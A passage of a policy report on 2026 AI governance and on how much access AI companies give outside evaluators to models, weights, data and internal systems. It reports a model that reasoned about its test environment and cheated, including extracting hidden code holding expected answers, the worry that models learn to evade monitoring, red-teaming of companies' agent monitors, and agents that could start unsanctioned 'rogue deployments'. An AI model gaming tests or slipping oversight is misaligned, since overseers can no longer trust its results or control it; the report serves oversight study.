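The accord includes outside audits, which were on the 2023 list. But it is an agreement between companies and only one government, that of the US, and a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty unless that government turns it into law.

### How governments answered

The United States gave the clearest refusal. Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the country "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI. The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to "constrain it with new global governance structure". ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported his remarks and those of other governments.

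China did not endorse an inspection agency at the meeting either. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, argued that every country should be free to choose its AI technology, and warned against "digital hegemony" and blocs that force others to take sides. He urged countries to promote open-source models, which an inspection agency could not control once they are released.

Britain and France were more receptive. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said AI companies were right to tell governments that companies alone could not prevent disaster. Britain plans to make control of AI central to its 2027 G20 presidency and to seek a single set of global standards. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age and called for international regulation. Neither country is home to the companies with the strongest models, so their support cannot replace American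 or Chinese consent.

The United States and China, the two countries whose consent matters most, have been discussing something narrower than inspections. In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng talked about notifying each other when an AI incident threatens national security, as Curi reported in *OpenAI proposes AI standards after U.S., China talks* (2026). After Xi Jinping's state visit that week, the White House took steps to set up an incident hotline and encourage further cooperation. Amodei welcomed these steps. A hotline is useful in a crisis, but each side decides what to report and neither can check for itself.

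American policy could change. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and their leaders have joined calls for AI legislation, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). But Trump would still be president, and a national law would not by itself create an international agency.

### Realism or self-interest?

A simple explanation for OpenAI's shift is Washington's opposition. A plan for licences and international inspectors had little chance with a government that rejects global regulation, but it might consider voluntary standards run by an American agency. OpenAI has also argued that national rules have to come first. *Keeping America out in front on AI* describes a strong national foundation as something the United States needs to lead on international standards. The 2023 post had a similar order, presumably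 with the agency last. On this reading, OpenAI has worked on the earlier steps because they are the ones available.

OpenAI has moved away from stricter rules in some ways, but since September 2026 it has also asked for mandatory national requirements, reversed its position on some state bills and argued for limits on capability. A company that only wanted to avoid regulation would have had little reason to do this, although public anger over the break-ins may have left OpenAI with less choice.

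Evidence of self-interest predates the standards proposal. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and Altman rejected prior approval in 2025 rather than defend his own earlier idea. Licences and approvals can delay products, while voluntary standards burden a company much less. OpenAI also had investors to consider. On 8 June 2026, it announced a confidential filing for a stock market listing, and Altman and Pachocki endorsed an international organisation the same day, according to The Executive Brief's *Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki map OpenAI’s “third phase” and IPO-day priorities*. In *Entirely automating everything is not the future we want*, Amir suspected that the main purpose of their plan was to make OpenAI look magnanimous before the listing. The shared date is weak evidence about motive, since a company preparing to list would publish its plans around then anyway.

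Five days after Lehane called for mandatory requirements, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, possibly in breach of California law (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The accusation is not a finding by a court or regulator.

American resistance to a world body may explain the absence of international inspectors, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI would keep an American evaluator weak. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's June 2026 plan for federal law could not block a model's deployment. A rival framework would let the government block or reverse deployments that fail. Leaving the evaluator without that power looks more like an attempt by OpenAI to protect its freedom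 to release products.

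## How much access to weights, data and training runs do AI companies give outsiders?

AI companies let a few chosen outsiders test models before release, and in 2026 some also gave reviewers access to internal documents, systems and staff for days or weeks. The companies granted this access voluntarily and could usually prevent confidential findings from being published. None of the reviews described below reports that an outsider received a copy of a closed model's weights or examined its training data.

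### Testing a model from outside

The simplest form of access is asking a model questions, usually through an API, which lets software send it requests. An inspector can see how the model behaves on those questions, and doesn't need the developer's permission to ask them once the model is public. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, lists fifteen METR evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. METR produced three, all on Chinese models, without the developer's involvement. The other twelve were partnerships with OpenAI or Anthropic, and none covered a Google model.

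Testing before release is more useful, because the developer can still fix what the testers find. OpenAI has partnerships for this with CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI said their work on capabilities and on safeguards against biological misuse had led to "concrete improvements in our systems". OpenAI did not say how long the testers had or what they could see. Anthropic gave METR early access to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, according to METR's *Updates*.

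Public models refuse many dangerous requests, so a tester may not be able to tell whether a model lacks a capability or is just refusing to use it. Testing a version without refusals solves this and also shows what the model could do for someone who stole it or got past the safeguards. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release in June, it received both the final model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual restrictions.

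OpenAI also let METR read the model's raw reasoning, the text it writes for itself before answering. An inspector can sometimes tell from this text whether a model has recognised that it is being tested or has cheated to reach the right answer. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason a good deal about its test environment, and caught it cheating more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

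The cheating made the main result almost meaningless. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400, if it discarded those attempts. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, but it relied partly on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

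METR was somewhat reassured that it could see GPT-5.6 Sol misbehave, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. But a later model that appeared to behave better might only have learned to evade OpenAI's monitoring. METR wrote that ordinary tests before release could not rule this out, and that outsiders would need deep access to internal systems to do so.

### Weights, training data and training records

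An inspector with the weights could retrain a model to look for abilities that questioning had missed, study its internal calculations, and confirm that the tested model was the one the company used. Outsiders can already do most of this with models whose weights are public, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. METR reviewed OpenAI's methods for studying the risks of gpt-oss and published its recommendations and OpenAI's response in October 2025. For the closed models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell, the deepest documented access outsiders have had to a model itself is to its answers and raw reasoning.

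With access to training data, an inspector could check whether a developer had included dangerous material, or whether test questions had leaked into the data and inflated the model's scores. OpenAI's description of the data for GPT-5.6 is too general for either check. It lists only broad sources: public internet material, information from partners, and information that users, trainers and researchers provide or generate.

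Records of a training run would show how much compute the run used and what behaviour the developer rewarded. For example, METR gave OpenAI credit for not training GPT-5.6 Sol against its written reasoning, because such training can teach a model to hide its intentions. A tester can't confirm this by questioning the model. Records could also reveal models that a company has not announced, which matters for any agreement that limits training.

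The closest case to an inspection of training records was at Anthropic, where a small METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team saw internal performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, and employee surveys. It also interviewed about 15 employees.

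METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Tests of finished models could not have supported the finding about compute. The estimate of pace is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falling to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models, so it had far less access than an inspector who could read the logs of a training run while it was under way.

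### Internal documents, systems and staff

Internal documents can show whether a company is as confident in private as it is in public. METR has published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, and Anthropic has given it private versions of some reports. In early 2026, for example, METR reviewed an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In August, Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators.

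The difference matters because Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for this risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but said those models might already have crossed the threshold. METR had been harsher in May about the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report, saying that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected, among other things, that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few people and poorly framed questions.

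Access to working systems lets reviewers check whether a company's safeguards work as described. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, with help from Anthropic's staff, and had found several new vulnerabilities. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes gaps that three weeks of deep access revealed in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents.

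The Hugging Face break-in led to something more like an accident investigation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, described what they learned during six days on OpenAI's premises. Two work for METR and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI first planned for two days, then invited them back twice. They could not question the model mainly responsible, because OpenAI had shut it down and withdrawn it even from its own researchers.

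Much less outside scrutiny has been documented at Google than at OpenAI or Anthropic. Google did take part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, along with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and confidential information about how it used and monitored them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it hard to shut down.

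### Who controls what the public learns

The terms of publication vary a great deal, even between reviews by the same organisation:

| Review in 2026 | Reviewers and time | Subject | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | METR, one month | Internal models at four companies | Each could withhold its confidential information or quit silently, but none could veto the report |
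| GPT-5.6 Sol | METR, duration not given | One model before release | OpenAI had to approve the post |
| Hugging Face break-in | Wijk and colleagues, six days | Agents' behaviour in the incident | OpenAI could redact information |
| Pace of AI research at Anthropic | METR, 11 weeks | Released and unreleased models, and company data | Anthropic could redact anything not public, but METR could disclose that it had done so |

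OpenAI reviewed and approved METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. The review was meant to protect confidential information, and METR said it changed none of the post's conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on confidential information. METR warned readers not to treat the test as robust formal oversight.

METR could freely share the main conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers know that evidence is missing, which is better than an undisclosed redaction, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it and can't check the result themselves.

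METR also depends on the companies' goodwill. It takes no payment for these reviews, but it needs the companies to give it access and free use of their models. METR admitted that, for the Frontier Risk Report, it challenged few redactions and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. Its public disagreements with Anthropic show that a voluntary reviewer can still criticise the company it reviews, but it can't return for another review if the company refuses.

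### Why companies limit access, and the replies

Theft is the strongest reason to withhold weights. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists encryption, detailed logs and a requirement that several people approve access among the protections for unreleased weights. Most of these controls would no longer protect a copy that an inspector took away, and the inspector would become another target. METR, an outside evaluator, disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys for using public models in March 2026, and that others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data in May. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but called both incidents near-misses.

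Trade secrets are a separate problem, because a reviewer can reveal a valuable research method without copying a file. Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable, and for a company that worries about the pace of AI, it is partly about safety. It is also convenient for the company, because an inspector would need to know how fast its research is moving. User privacy matters most for training data, some of which comes from users.

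Evaluators can address some of these concerns by changing how they work. METR sorts confidential information into six levels and restricts details of unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codename. Supervised work on company premises, as in the Hugging Face investigation, goes further because reviewers can examine material without taking it away. This resembles managed access in nuclear inspection and can greatly reduce the risk of theft, but reviewers will still remember what they read, and the company still has to agree on what they may publish.

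Companies already accept some outside audits. OpenAI's security programme, which covers weights, training data and customer data, undergoes the standard audits that business customers expect. The auditors check how well OpenAI protects this information, but not whether its models are safe. Still, their work suggests that confidentiality justifies controlling access carefully but not refusing it altogether.

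### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act creates the clearest legal power to demand access to a model. As adopted in 2024, it lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model when the company's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or when the Commission is investigating serious risks across the EU. The Commission can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts. Developers must also keep records of where their training data came from and the compute they used, and hand them over on request.

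The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission can enforce these duties with fines. Its access provision does not mention weights, though "other technical means" might cover them. The Act applies to models that companies put on the European market, so it might not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

American state laws focus on disclosure. Lehane (2026) writes in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that California set the basic disclosure rules, New York adopted a similar approach, and Illinois added independent verification of key disclosures. A verifier could do that largely by comparing a company's statements with its records, without testing the model or seeing its weights.

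OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework says only that OpenAI "may" seek input from outside experts, including independent evaluators. OpenAI often does more in practice, as the METR reviews show, but the framework does not require it to.

### OpenAI's blueprint for federal law

OpenAI's blueprint of 2 June 2026 would make some of this voluntary access mandatory. Large developers would have to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they had met safety requirements and followed their own safety frameworks. OpenAI also wanted Congress to require CAISI evaluations before a model's public release, once CAISI had the staff and expertise to do them.

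Under a further requirement, organisations certified by CAISI would periodically assess progress towards recursive self-improvement, powerful models in internal use, security and internal monitoring. METR has studied these subjects by invitation. They also matter before release, so testing only the finished product would be too late. But OpenAI did not specify whether assessors could examine weights, training data or the logs of a training run. It asked developers only to share "appropriate" measurements of self-improvement.

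CAISI could only recommend changes, and the developer would publish the findings and explain its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, for example because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. This would keep an underfunded agency from holding up products, but it would also let Congress make the test meaningless by underfunding CAISI. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, pointed out that the requirement would bind companies only to the extent that CAISI could keep up with them.

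The think tank was more worried that states could lose their rules before the federal system worked. OpenAI wants federal law to override state laws on the same risks, and Congress could do that at once. But the methods for measuring self-improvement and the certified assessors do not exist yet and might take years to develop. The think tank suggested that, with only about five frontier companies to assess, government assessors might be quicker and more independent than a new private industry.

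In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the blogger Zvi thought the plan was much better than he had expected, but doubted that the government would enforce it. He argued that a million-dollar fine would not deter companies this large, and that even a billion-dollar fine probably would not, so regulators need a way to force compliance. He also quoted the policy writer Dean W. Ball, who supported giving the tests to a civilian agency because that would help keep them from becoming a licensing system.

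OpenAI did not say what should happen if CAISI found a model too dangerous to release. Zvi expected national security officials to step in if a result was alarming enough, whether or not the law gave them that power. This became more believable that summer, when OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to users the White House had approved, as Zvi reported in *GPT-5.6*. The government can therefore restrict a release without the power that OpenAI would deny CAISI, but a company's cooperation with the White House gives outsiders no right to see the evidence behind the decision.
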